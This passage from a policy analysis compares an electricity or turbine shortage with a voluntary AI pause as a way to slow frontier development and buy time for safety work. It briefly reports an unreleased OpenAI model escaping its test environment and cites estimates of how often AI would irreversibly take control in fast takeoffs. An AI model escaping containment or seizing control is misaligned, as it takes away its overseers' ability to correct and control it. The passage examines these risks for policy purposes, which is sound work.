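This reasoning applies only partly to electricity. Researchers would also keep working on existing chips during a short power shortage. After six weeks without new power, world compute would be only about 7 percent below its trend. But a shortage would leave less compute for training, experiments and AI agents alike, so developers could not make up for a postponed training run by moving its chips to other research.

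Six weeks without new power would delay AI by about 27 days, according to the rule that links capability to compute. That is about ten times the estimate for Anthropic's delay, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and only one of them concerns the whole world. If all the missing power then arrived at once, most of the 27-day delay would disappear.

A lasting shortage is more like the 15 percent limit on capabilities research discussed earlier. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from that limit would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

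### How a shortage differs from a chosen pause

Anthropic's delay may do more for safety than two or three days suggests. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees who worked on advancing its models to projects in areas such as alignment. Anthropic will also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources to safety when it paused frontier training in the summer, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

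A power shortage would not move anyone to safety work, and it would end when enough power arrived, whether or not the models were safe. With a construction moratorium, a government can at least choose when it starts and what has to happen before it ends.

A chosen slowdown can also include measures that make AI safer directly. As an illustration, AI Futures Project supposes that AI would irreversibly take control in 75 percent of full-speed takeoffs, and that strict limits on risk could reduce this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The reduction would come partly from slowing companies down and partly from encouraging them to withdraw models that behaved dangerously and to choose safer designs.

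Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development to how well security and institutions are keeping up. Nobody could adjust a turbine shortage to match their progress.

An electricity shortage is harder for companies to escape than a voluntary pause, which is an advantage. A company can break its own promise to pause, or lose its lead to a rival that never made one, but no company can simply decide to end a shortage. However, developers that already have electricity can keep going, and they are not necessarily the most careful.

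### When a shortage would help or do harm

A shortage would improve safety most if it slowed the leading developers in both the United States and China at a time when AI was capable enough for researchers to study its dangers and use it in their work. Developers or governments would also have to keep enough chips available for safety research, and power would have to return gradually. A worldwide turbine shortage around 2028 might meet some of these conditions, but it would probably slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because China has spare electricity.

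A shortage would make little difference if AI had already automated its own research and software progress no longer depended on new hardware. It would also make little difference if governments acted only in response to new capabilities. If the shortage delayed those capabilities by a year, governments would start preparing a year later and be no better prepared when dangerous AI appeared.

An American shortage could do harm if it began years before dangerous AI existed. Chinese developers might catch up while American companies cut safety research to serve paying customers. If those companies also stockpiled chips and then received the power they had lacked within a few months, they would have a strong reason to use it all at once to regain their lead. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new generation of models than if there had been no shortage.
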